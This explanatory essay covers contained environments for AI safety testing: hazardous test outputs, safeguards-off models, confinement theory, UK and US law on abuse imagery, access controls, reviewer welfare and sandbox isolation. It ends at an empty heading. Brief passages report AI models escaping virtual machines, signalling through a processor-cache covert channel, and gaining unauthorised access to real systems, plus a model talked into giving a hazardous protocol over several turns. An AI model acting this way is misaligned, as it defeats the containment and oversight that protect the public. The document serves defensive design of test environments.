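# Isolated and audited environments for handling sensitive content in AI safety testing

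## Why safety tests produce dangerous material, and what has to be contained

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or abuse a child. The most direct test is to ask for that help and examine the response. If the model is capable, the testers now hold some of the material they were trying to prevent, such as a synthesis route, working attack code or an unlawful image. They therefore work in a *controlled environment*, an isolated computer system that restricts who may enter and logs what they do. The *raw material* must stay inside. It consists of the unfiltered prompts, answers, code, images and transcripts that could do harm if they got out. Anything else can leave only through the *release gate*, the single exit, where *filters* approve or block each item. A filter can be a fixed rule, a classifier,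 a language model or a human reviewer.

Engineers often call such a system a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines one as a controlled, instrumented environment with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. Its model has a separate term for residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. In safety testing, some things also have to cross on purpose, because a test is not much use to regulators or other researchers if they can't read its results.

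### One test, from prompt to publication

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, set out to measure how much 12 commercial language models would help a non-expert cause chemical or biological harm. Their pipeline is fairly ordinary, and dangerous material appears at every stage.

The dangerous material starts with the prompts, before any model has run. The team assembled 3,773 multiple-choice science questions, 200 open-ended "harm queries" and 298 scenario seeds. Each seed contains a believable work setting, a harmful goal hidden inside it, a persona for the attacker and a series of increasingly insistent requests. Anyone who obtained the seeds would have a ready-made collection of ways to persuade a model to assist with harmful goals.

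The tested model also produces dangerous material. An automated attacker runs five rounds per seed, or 1,490 turns for each model, and chooses each step according to whether the model refused, partly complied or complied in its last reply. In one scenario, presented as a fire department's hazardous-materials drill, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters but was supplying a complete operational protocol by the fifth round. The harm queries take a single exchange each, and the published compliance rates imply that the 12 models answered about 2,200 of 2,400. Not all of these answers are dangerous. Three-quarters of the queries come from collections about laboratory safety and protocols, so much of the output is presumably ordinary bench science, stored in the same files as the dangerous material.

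In a smaller cybersecurity trial, three of the models could run real commands inside a sandbox with no internet connection. The hazardous output included actions as well as text, and the logs recorded the models' reasoning, the contents of their tool calls and their final replies.

Next, the *grader*, the person or model that scores the answers, has to read them. Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the main grader. They also had models from five other families re-score samples of 90 dialogues and 360 answers, and gave 50 dialogues and 50 answers to three human experts, who worked from the original logs. These checks improved the measurement, but each one also created another copy of the material or exposed it to another reader. The analyst who turns scores into findings also has to handle the material. For example, when seven long transcripts turned out to have been cut short,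 the team restored them from the raw logs and had them scored again.

The team published aggregate statistics and two worked examples with the operational details blanked out. It also released the code, the documentation and redacted prompt templates. Access to the seeds, queries, question banks, raw answers, logs and full grader instructions is controlled. The team says this is because the content is hazardous and the model providers' terms forbid passing on raw answers. Developers publish in much the same way. For example, Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form, with a section on what the company redacts.

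Trials with human participants spread the material further. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Anthropic's Claude model stripped of its safeguards. At least three outside organisations were involved. The contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

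### What the raw material is, and whom it can hurt

A controlled environment for safety testing may hold several quite different things.

| Raw material | Typical form in a test | Who suffers if it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related text and designs | A protocol with its gaps filled in; a DNA design meant to evade screening | The public |
| Exploit code | A working attack on a software flaw | Owners and users of that software |
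| Illegal images | Sexual images of children, made by a model or held to test a classifier | The children depicted, and staff who see them |
| Personal data | Names, addresses or passwords that a model recalls or finds | The people concerned |
| Secret test questions | Prompts, answer keys, scoring rubrics | The test itself, and the public where a question teaches something |

Staff belong in more than one row of the table. An image can harm the person who has to review it even if it never leaves the building, so isolating the system does not prevent that harm.

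The harm from an escape also varies within a row. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic benchmark in which models try to rediscover 1,829 software vulnerabilities that are already public. Attackers would learn fairly little about where the flaws are from a leaked transcript of that test. A similar transcript about an unrepaired flaw would help them break into systems, and a filter might not be able to distinguish the two.

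There is some direct evidence that weapons-related test material is more than a theoretical danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document released with the model, describes how the company asked experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate them. The experts judged the scenarios, which now exist as files somewhere, largely feasible, although none considered the model's help equal to that of a world-leading specialist. The system card also covers a test in which models design DNA fragments that could evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The hazardous output of that test is a string of letters, which a reviewer skimming for alarming words would miss.

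Test questions are easy to overlook because many look harmless. Model developers train on text gathered from the internet, so a question that reaches the public web can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well from memory. Jin and colleagues note that a study cannot itself measure this exposure. They propose making the question bank replaceable and keeping a fixed subset of questions in each new version so that scores stay on one scale, though so far they have tried this way of linking versions only on synthetic data. Some questions are hazardous as well as secret. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an account of more than 150 hours that biosecurity experts spent probing a model, Anthropic warned that automated tests built on expert knowledge were likely to be sensitive themselves.

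### Why testers switch the safeguards off

One objection is that nobody needs to create this material, because released models refuse dangerous requests and a tester could record only the refusals.

A refusal hides what the tester is trying to measure. Jin and colleagues had this problem when they tested models through the providers' commercial interfaces, as the public gets them. Three Claude models returned an empty reply in 68 to 79 per cent of the turns, apparently because a filter on the provider's side dropped the text before it arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 99.6 out of 100 if empty replies count as successful defences, but 23.7 if scenarios that produced only empty replies count as zero. Neither score measures how the model behaves without the filter. On the harm queries, which the same model usually did answer, its answers received the highest average severity rating of the twelve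 models.

Refusals have also obstructed laboratory work on how models produce harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models with some internal connections removed that refused nearly every request about harm, including requests only to recognise or explain it. The researchers had to bypass these refusals to find out whether the models had lost the underlying ability or still had it.

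Testers need to know whether a model is incapable of a dangerous task or only held back by its safeguards, because those safeguards may not stay in place. Users find ways past them, and thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Developers also sometimes remove safeguards deliberately. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. One is sold to everyone with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and the other is sold to approved organisations. Testing only the safeguarded product would show how well the safeguards work, but not what the model can do without them.

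Testers therefore use a *safeguards-off model*, a version tested without its usual refusals or safety classifiers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot that it calls "helpful-only", because refusals were lowering results in red teaming (deliberate attack by testers), human trials and some automated tests. The helpful-only model still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that some of its errors, such as overconfident plans and guessed quantities, may be worse than in the finished product. A safeguards-off score is therefore an estimate of what the model can do, though probably a much better one than a refusal rate.

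Multiple-choice tests produce no hazardous text, but in the FUSE results, knowledge scores were a weak guide to how severe a model's written answers would be. The rank correlation was 0.47, and with only 12 models the uncertainty ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive. A harmless stand-in task is more promising. Anthropic had biologists work with AI specialists on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen, to see whether generalists with a model could match specialists. Such an exercise shows a good deal about expertise while producing a defensive plan, but it assumes that skill at defence carries over to attack, and the company ran hazardous tests alongside it. On present evidence, stand-ins can reduce the amount of hazardous material that testing produces but cannot replace it. Developers who refused to generate any would have to guess at the risk they most need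 to understand.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) discussed this sort of leak in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass anything on to anyone else. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak will usually leave no sign.

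Lampson sorted the ways data can leak from a program into three kinds. A program can write to storage that an outsider later reads. It can misuse a legitimate channel. In Lampson's example, the program's owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the amounts on it can encode the customer's data. It can also use a covert channel, which was never intended to carry information, for example by making the whole machine run slower or faster in a pattern that another program can observe.

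Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His next rule is more useful for safety tests: if a confined program calls another program, that program must be either trusted by the customer or confined too. A grader that runs on another company's servers is such a program. If the tested model is sealed but its answers are sent out for scoring, the boundary moves to wherever the grader's operator keeps its logs. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, and a service that stores or trains on its inputs breaks that rule.

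Test results are like the bill in Lampson's example, because they have to leave the environment and are computed from the hazardous text. Lampson advised restricting the bill's format until it could carry only a few bits or tens of bits, and he thought that reaching zero would take much more drastic measures. The problem is worse in a safety test in one way, because a grader can leak material simply by being thorough and quoting what it read, whereas Lampson feared a program whose author wanted the data. Deliberate escape is also a concern, as Anthropic acknowledged after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents that it reported in July 2026.

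### What carries over from confidential data

Statistical agencies have long let people study material that must not get out. In 2003, the UK Office for National Statistics drew up a framework, later known as the Five Safes, for a secure facility where academics could analyse confidential records. The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* gives short definitions: safe projects have the data owners' approval and serve the public good; safe people are trained and authorised; safe settings prevent unauthorised use; safe outputs have passed screening; and safe data has been treated to protect confidentiality.

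Four of the Five Safes transfer with little change, since a safety test also needs an approved purpose, vetted staff, a sealed system and a check on what leaves. The fifth, safe data, does not transfer in its usual sense. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, the guide of a British research data service, explains that its data contain no direct identifiers such as names or dates of birth. An economist can study wages without names, but a grader has to see the dangerous part of an answer to judge how dangerous it is.

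Doing without safe data is a smaller loss than it sounds. In *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, Green and Ritchie (2023) recount that the original version had only four parts, and that the statistics office added safe data later to cover openly published data as well. They treat the five parts as controls that an operator adjusts together. Open data relies entirely on controls in the data itself, while an isolated facility sets the other four controls high and does the minimum to the data. A safety test goes slightly further than the isolated facility, with no controls in the data and more reliance on the other four, especially control of outputs.

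Under safe data, Green and Ritchie ask whether a project holds more than it needs, which is still a useful question. The FUSE team found that 38 of its 200 harm queries were near-copies of others. Running those 38 across 12 models meant more than 450 extra requests for very little extra information. Green and Ritchie also describe the Five Safes framework as a way of thinking, not a solution, and they call one government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. The framework gives operators no way to tell whether output screening works.

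### Twenty thousand graded answers

In a hypothetical but realistic case, testers ask a model with its safeguards turned off questions about hazardous chemistry and collect 20,000 answers. A grader scores each answer from 1 (useless to an attacker) to 5 (ready to use) and writes a short reason for the score. The answers will never leave the controlled environment, but researchers outside it ask for the scores and reasons.

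The scores are close to Lampson's ideal bill. Each is a choice among five values and carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so all 20,000 total less than six kilobytes. A thirty-word reason, at roughly one bit per letter, carries something like a hundred times as much information as a score, and nobody has fixed in advance what the free text may contain.

Yet outsiders need the reasons to check the work. In the FUSE study, the main grader rated harmful answers an average of 18 points higher than the human experts did on a 100-point scale. It also gave models from the GPT family, its own, higher severity scores than other graders did. The scores alone would not explain these differences, but the reasons might show that the grader was giving longer answers higher scores or treating textbook chemistry as secret knowledge.

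Of the 20,000 reasons, 400 (2 per cent) quote hazardous detail from the answer they discuss, and the rest are harmless. The hazardous ones probably cluster among the high scores, since the natural way to justify a 5 is to cite the step that earned it. The people running the environment don't know how many reasons are hazardous or which ones they are. At half a minute each, one reviewer would need about four working weeks to read all 20,000.

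## Who may create, keep and view the material

Before anyone reads those 20,000 answers, the people running the environment have to decide who may read them. They can largely make that decision themselves for hazardous chemistry, but criminal law takes precedence for sexual images of children, and it was not written with safety testers in mind.

### Abuse images and the criminal law

In the UK it is an offence to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, an AI-generated picture will most likely count as a "pseudo-photograph", an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture and gets one has therefore created an illegal image. Storing it for a colleague to grade is also possession, and sending it to them may be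 distribution.

Testers also risk producing criminal images by accident, which could be an offence. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, welcomed a change in the law for this reason in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, similarly told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to the official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

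The Protection of Children Act 1978 excuses a person who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But few company lawyers would approve a testing programme that relied on this defence, because the developer would have to raise it after being charged and then persuade a court that a routine product test qualified.

A developer could lawfully count a model's refusals, but if a test request succeeded, the developer had potentially committed an offence. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office said that developers could therefore neither find out when their safeguards failed nor check that a repair had worked. They could still test the relevant capabilities separately, such as whether a model produces sexual images of adults and whether it depicts children realistically. These tests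 give a rough idea of what the model can do, but they don't show whether the safeguards would stop it from combining those capabilities.

### The UK testing defence

The government proposed a "technology testing defence" on 12 November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which deal with testing, came into force on 29 June.

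Those sections can protect people only once the Secretary of State uses the power in section 111 to make regulations containing the defence. Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. Ministers must also consult the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on anything within those bodies' powers. The UK Government's factsheet of May 2026 describes the defence as a delegated power to permit testing. Until ministers use that power, a tester who generates an illegal image runs much the same risk of prosecution as in 2025.

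Parliament listed the offences that the defence may cover, with twelve entries for England and Wales and similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offences include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. One entry, possessing a "paedophile manual", concerns text and so matters for chatbots as much as for image models. In his letter *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) to the opposition's Lord Davies, the minister, Hanson, used advice on grooming techniques as an example of what the wider power would let people test for. Nothing on the list concerns weapons or hacking.

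The list also includes a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. This could affect anyone who prepares an image model with its safeguards off. The government says it is targeting offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images, and states in its factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. But the wording of the offence is broader and covers anyone who adapts "a thing" for use in creating such images. That might well include a tester who fine-tunes a model to find out how harmful its outputs could be in the worst case. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026, and any exception for testers depends on the regulations.

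The list of offences that the testing defence may cover does not include section 99 of the Act, which has been in force since June and makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images of adults. A tester charged under section 99 would have to use that section's own defences, for example by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool on people who had not consented. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

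Another gap affects people who build filters. Under the Act, the purpose of testing must be to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. A classifier that only recognises abuse images does not create them. The Act also covers activities "in connection with" a qualifying test, which may include the use of a classifier that guards the model under test. A developer who wants to measure the classifier alone, on a stored set of illegal images, has a weaker case.

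#### Authorisation, conditions and retention

Only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised will be able to use the defence. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. The memorandum adds officials in the Home Office and other departments. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, which the UK Government regards as essentially contractual or regulatory. It argues that the people who need to test will change, and that a delay in authorising them could leave a dangerous tool unexamined.

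The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, or leave the Secretary of State to set them case by case. They may also let ministers vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, provide for fees to recover costs, and make it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Hanson promised peers strict mandatory safeguards. The UK Government also committed to bringing together experts in AI and child safety to help design them. The group's remit includes protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and looking after the researchers.

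The Act sets no rule on how long a tester may keep the images. An earlier version of the bill expressly allowed regulations to authorise "the retention of information" in connection with tests, but the enacted version drops those words. Ministers could presumably still set a retention period as a condition, and they will need to, because there are reasons both to delete the images and to keep them. Deleting each image as soon as someone has graded it reduces the harm from a leak, but then nobody can check the grade later or rerun an improved classifier on the same image.

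According to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025), the NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that the law would permit testing without requiring it. Testing remained voluntary, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce does not have to apply for authorisation.

### The position in the United States

American federal law creates much the same difficulty. Section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes possession a crime, and the definition in section 2256 includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. Section 1466A covers obscene drawings and other images even if no real child exists. A narrow defence to possession protects someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A safety test would normally fail both conditions, because it generates images in bulk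 and keeps them for grading.

Online services that come across such images must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and since the REPORT Act of 2024 they must preserve the reported material for a year. Federal law limits their liability for doing this and requires them to minimise the number of employees with access. These rules don't obviously protect a company whose own staff deliberately generate an image rather than find it in a customer's account.

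By the end of 2025, Congress had enacted nothing comparable to section 111. A Senate bill from that year, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have limited the liability of developers who screened their training data for abuse images under federal guidelines. Because screening finds images that already exist, the bill would not have settled whether testers may create new ones. UK legislation goes further, but testers there will be little better off until ministers make the regulations.

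### Nuclear secrets

For nuclear weapons, the law limits who may even know the information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, no matter who wrote it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In principle, a model could assemble some of it from public sources, and the tester reading the answer might not be cleared to hold it.

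The courts have never settled how far this doctrine binds private authors. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb that the writer had pieced together largely from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

When a test covers classified subjects, a developer's ordinary staff can't reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and an official who corrected them might disclose a secret. From 2024, Anthropic addressed this by letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, test Claude models in a top-secret environment, using government specialists with the necessary clearances.

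The agency and Anthropic later developed a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. Officials wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level they could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to write artificial test prompts. This gave Anthropic a usable safeguard without its needing to learn the secrets behind it. But Anthropic has to take the agency's judgement largely on trust, since its engineers can't inspect the evidence. Special hardware may reduce that dependence by letting two parties run a test while each hides its secrets from the other.

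Most chemical, biological and cybersecurity material is not regulated this strictly, but other laws may still apply. In the UK, for example, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist, although academic research can be a reasonable excuse. For the hypothetical chemistry test, and for most tests like it, the organisation's own access rules mainly determine who may create, keep and view the material.

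### Who decides on access today

In 2023, Anthropic built a secure interface for biosecurity experts to probe its model, without the monitoring and enforcement tools it used on its public products. Omitting those tools was probably reasonable for a small group the company had picked itself, but it would be harder to defend for a trial whose participants and graders come from several outside firms.

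In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined how developers give outside evaluators access. They did the work for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, with support from Google. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts from AI developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and government.

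Developers decide on access case by case, security expectations are inconsistent, and organisations describe the same level of access in different words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to versions without safeguards where appropriate, but does not define "sufficient access".

The workshops produced a matrix that rates eight kinds of access as high, medium or low for each applicable security risk, such as theft of the model, stolen credentials or accidental exposure. Permission to change a model's internals was the riskiest, with high ratings for manipulation, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation and access that outlasts its purpose. Permission to send prompts and read the answers was among the least risky overall. So was access to evaluation data and results, although evaluation data received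 a high rating for accidental exposure.

These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and the real incidents that illustrate them mostly happened outside safety evaluations. The matrix also reflects a developer's worries more than the public's, focusing mainly on theft, copying or corruption of the model. The team recommends that evaluators have policies for storing, moving and retaining transcripts, but lists this under protection against model theft, presumably because a competitor could train a copy on the answers. Someone mainly worried about a leaked chemistry protocol would probably rate evaluation data as more dangerous than Hurel and colleagues do.

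### Roles and rights

A controlled environment can be stricter than a simple list of approved people. In the chemistry test, the person who starts the run doesn't need to read the answers, and the person who reads them doesn't need to be able to send anything out. One workable division looks like this:

| Role | Rights | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Test author | Write questions and scoring rules | Reading the answers |
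| Operator | Start and stop runs; see counts and error codes | Reading the answers; changing the scoring rules |
| Reader | Read and score an assigned batch | Downloading; approving release |
| Release approver | Read items that someone else has proposed for release; approve or reject them | Running tests; proposing items |
| Administrator | Add and remove rights after approval | Reading the answers; approving their own requests |

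This applies *least privilege*, the principle of giving each person only the rights their task requires. Hurel and colleagues include it among the established security practices that evaluators should adopt, along with limits on the time and purpose of access. In the example, a specialist checking the grader's highest scores might get only the few hundred answers that scored 5, since the task does not require the other nineteen thousand.

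The same rules should apply to software. If a language model does the grading, its account needs permission to read answers and write scores, but not to open network connections or read other projects. Lampson's rule about calls to other programs requires this.

It matters most that the person who reads the model's answers is not the person who approves release. A researcher who has spent a month on a study wants to publish it and can easily miss that a quoted sentence reveals too much. The release approver has no such stake but needs to know enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous detail, and in a small field the only qualified people may be the researcher's own colleagues. A team of five may also struggle to fill all five roles. If some must be combined, test author and operator are the safest pair, because neither needs to see the answers.

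### Approval by two people

A two-person rule should cover serious actions such as loading a model with its safeguards off, giving someone the right to read raw answers, and copying a large batch to another system. One person makes the request and a second approves it. The software refuses to proceed if both steps come from the same account.

The benefit depends on whether the second person checks the request. Suppose each person would let through one improper request in ten. The pair would let through one in a hundred if they judge independently, but still one in ten if the second trusts the first, in which case the rule adds little more than a delay. An approver therefore needs to see the purpose of the request, the number of items and the date access will end. It helps if the approver doesn't report to the person asking. Organisations also have to keep the number of requests down, since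 someone who approves fifty a day will soon stop reading them.

### Credentials that expire

The system must verify the identity of anyone who has been given a role. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring several proofs of identity at login, including a physical security key, and then issuing credentials that expire automatically. In practice, a user logs in and receives a *token*, a piece of data that the system accepts in place of a password for a limited period, perhaps an hour. A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires.

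An access token that lasts an hour gives little protection if a thief can keep renewing it. The RUSI study includes the case of Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, from which attackers stole tokens in 2025. They used them to copy large volumes of customer data from systems run by Salesforce, a business-software company. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The environment therefore has to check at each renewal that the person still has the role, and it should tie the token to a particular machine.

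An hour is also long enough to copy the whole set. If each of the 20,000 chemistry answers is about 500 words long, together they take up roughly 60 megabytes, which an ordinary connection can transfer in seconds. A reader who spends half a minute on each answer needs only 120 an hour. A cap slightly above that rate would hardly inconvenience an honest reader, and it would limit a thief to a tiny fraction of the set before the token expired.

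### Taking access away

People often keep access after they no longer need it. A contractor finishes, a project closes or someone changes teams, and the account stays open because no one is responsible for removing it. Hurel and colleagues call this *access persistence* and treat it, along with stolen credentials, as a problem that makes every other risk worse. Their example is a Business Insider report that a contractor to Anthropic left an internal folder open to anyone. The example is weak because it shows a badly configured folder rather than an unclosed account, and no one has found evidence of misuse. But the general problem is well known in computer security, and there is no reason to expect AI evaluators to close accounts more reliably than other organizations do.

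Each grant of access should have an end date from the start, so that it expires unless someone decides to renew it. Hurel and colleagues also recommend offboarding procedures, regular checks for dormant accounts and contract terms that end access on a fixed date. When someone leaves, the administrator has to cancel their open sessions, refresh tokens and program keys as well as their password. Direct access to the underlying machines deserves the most attention, because Hurel and colleagues rate it the hardest to detect and revoke. Access logs help by showing which accounts are still in use.

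Revoking someone's access doesn't remove the copies they have already made. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Cancelling the researchers' access would not have removed it from there. For the same reason, readers should see raw material only on a screen managed by the controlled environment, with no way to download it. They could still photograph the screen or remember a protocol, so it still matters who is allowed to read the material.

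### What viewing does to the reviewers

Most of the evidence on how such material affects people who view it for work comes from content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. In a survey of moderators that Spence and colleagues published in 2024, those who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma. Supportive colleagues appeared to reduce the effect. A survey at one point in time can't prove that exposure caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

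Altering images can reduce their emotional impact on reviewers. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) measured the mood and work quality of working reviewers at Google with and without altered images. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact. Blurring the whole image was less successful because reviewers found it hard to do their job. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) instead showed online workers a blurred image and let them reveal parts of it when they needed to. This reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate.

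So greyscale is a sensible default, and blurring seems to work when the reviewer controls it. However, both studies measured fairly immediate reactions, and neither shows that the changes prevent lasting illness. The tools may also be less suited to safety tests, because a grader judging how realistic a generated image is, or how old the person in it looks, may need the colour and detail they remove. Neither tool helps with text. A reviewer of written abuse scenarios could read a machine-written summary first and open the full answer only if the score was in doubt, but this would mean relying on the summary.

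Facebook agreed to some of these measures in 2020, when it settled a lawsuit by moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress and other conditions. It paid $52 million and promised tools that would mute sound and show videos in black and white by default, along with regular sessions with mental health professionals. Counselling and limits on daily viewing are now common recommendations, but there is less evidence that they work than there is for greyscale. Both are still worth having, and limits reduce the amount of exposure, which the survey linked to distress.

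Time limits on reviewing conflict with least privilege. Suppose the 20,000 items were images and no reviewer could spend more than four hours a day on them. At half a minute each, the job would take about 167 hours, or 42 reviewer-days. One person would need more than eight weeks. Four people could finish in about two weeks, and each would see a quarter as many images, but four people would then have access to illegal images instead of one. For abuse images, the larger team is probably right, because a lone reviewer is likely to be harmed and the extra reviewers can work under supervision on screens that don't allow copying. For a nuclear or chemical protocol, the smaller team makes more sense, because the main danger is one careless or dishonest reader and the text upsets hardly anyone.

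### Whether tight access shuts out independent testers

All these controls are expensive and slow, and developers can use them as a respectable reason to turn people away. A university group may not be able to pay for security assessments or wait months for vetting. A company may also indefinitely delay vetting a researcher whose last paper embarrassed it. Independent testing exists partly because developers have commercial reasons to overlook problems, so letting them choose their testers partly defeats its purpose.

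Hurel and colleagues accept much of this. They cite earlier research showing that some companies have given outsiders almost no access to unreleased models, and a UK government paper on AI assurance that found evaluators struggling to get the information they need. They reply that unclear security is one reason developers refuse access. A developer that can't tell how dangerous a request is will tend to refuse it, and agreed levels of access, with known protections for each, would leave it less excuse to do so.

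They propose that developers and evaluators do three things. The first is to settle on common terms, such as a scale of access that runs from sending prompts, through partial access to the model's workings, to full access to its weights and training data. The second is to agree on standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access, and for telling each other about incidents. The third is to collect evidence from real evaluations to correct the matrix. The list of controls also includes safe-harbour terms, which protect researchers acting in good faith from legal claims.

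The reply works against excessive caution but much less well against bad faith, because a developer can adopt the shared vocabulary and still refuse access. The study makes the developer solely responsible for every technical control, while responsibility for most of the procedures and all of the contract terms is joint. Whoever runs the controls makes the final decision on access, unless a regulator or an independent body can overrule them. The UK testing defence has a similar weakness, except that a minister makes the final decision instead of the developer.

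Granting the rights to create and view material separately could partly solve this problem. An outside group could write its own questions, have an operator run them inside the environment, and receive only the scores. Nobody in the group would need permission to read hazardous answers, so vetting could be light and quick. A vetted reader, chosen by someone other than the developer, could check a random sample of the scores against the answers. The group would learn less than it would from reading the transcripts, and might miss a grading flaw that only a full reading would reveal. But many more researchers could take part, and a developer would find it harder to justify refusing them on security grounds.

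## Sealing the environment

Access rules restrict people, but the tested model may also be able to move material. In the chemistry test, the model only writes text and cannot send it anywhere. Many cybersecurity tests use an *agent*, a model that works through a task over many steps by running commands and using other software. An agent can copy files and contact or attack other computers, so the environment has to keep the raw material in and protect outsiders from the agent.

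Engineers build the seal in layers because each layer depends on an assumption that may turn out to be false.

### Containers and virtual machines

The innermost layer is a set of limits that the operating system places on a running program, or process. The system can hide files from the process, cap its memory and reject requests the process has no reason to make. A *container* combines such limits and gives the program a private view of the machine. A faulty program in a container can use up only its own memory allowance, and one test can't read another's answers.

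All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Relying on them means assuming that the agent won't find a flaw in the kernel and that somebody has switched the limits on. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. The service runs the model's code as root, the most powerful account on a system, and leaves out several optional protections, including a filter on requests to the kernel. The paper doesn't claim that the service would withstand a malicious program on the same machine. This setup may be reasonable for a model learning to repair software, but it would be a poor choice for a hacking test, where a model with its safeguards off may behave much like a malicious program.

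A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer, including the kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the real computer, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines. This barrier is stronger but more expensive. To give every sandbox its own virtual machine, Yan and colleagues would need whole physical servers or a way to run one virtual machine inside another.

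Virtual machines are safe only if the software and processor running them keep them apart. OpenAI tested this in 2026 by having teams of agents attack its own systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents found flaws that let them escape from virtual machines. They also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, and timing how long it took to load. This is one of Lampson's covert channels, and network rules can't block it because it doesn't use the network.

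### Network rules inside and outside the sandbox

A container or virtual machine can have an internet connection, so the operator has to separately control *egress*, the network traffic leaving a system. The usual method is an *allowlist*, which permits traffic only to listed destinations. A list of forbidden destinations would be much weaker, since nobody can list every website an agent might misuse.

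The operator can put these rules inside the sandbox. In the Amazon service, a setup program installs them before the agent starts, and the agent's container lacks the privileges to change them. They block all outgoing traffic except replies to permitted requests and messages within the sandbox. This stops a program that simply tries to open a connection. The protection depends on the agent being unable to gain the setup program's privileges, which is doubtful if the agent can break out of its container.

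Blocking a sandbox's outgoing connections is also not enough if others can connect to it. Yan and colleagues found that, in an earlier version of the service, an unrelated sandbox could run commands inside ones that had no outgoing access. In a safety test, a sandbox with internet access could have read the raw material in another and passed it on. The service now requires a separate access token for each sandbox and restricts which machines can connect to it. Adding network rules for both outgoing and incoming connections raised the typical time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

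A separate set of rules belongs on the host computer or on network equipment outside the sandbox, where even an agent that controls everything inside the sandbox can't edit them. These rules work only if the allowlist is correct and every service on it is safe. Most agents need a few services, such as a package repository or a DNS resolver. If one of these can reach the internet, an agent that takes control of it can too. By Lampson's rule, the operator has to either trust each service or confine it as well.

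### A physically disconnected network

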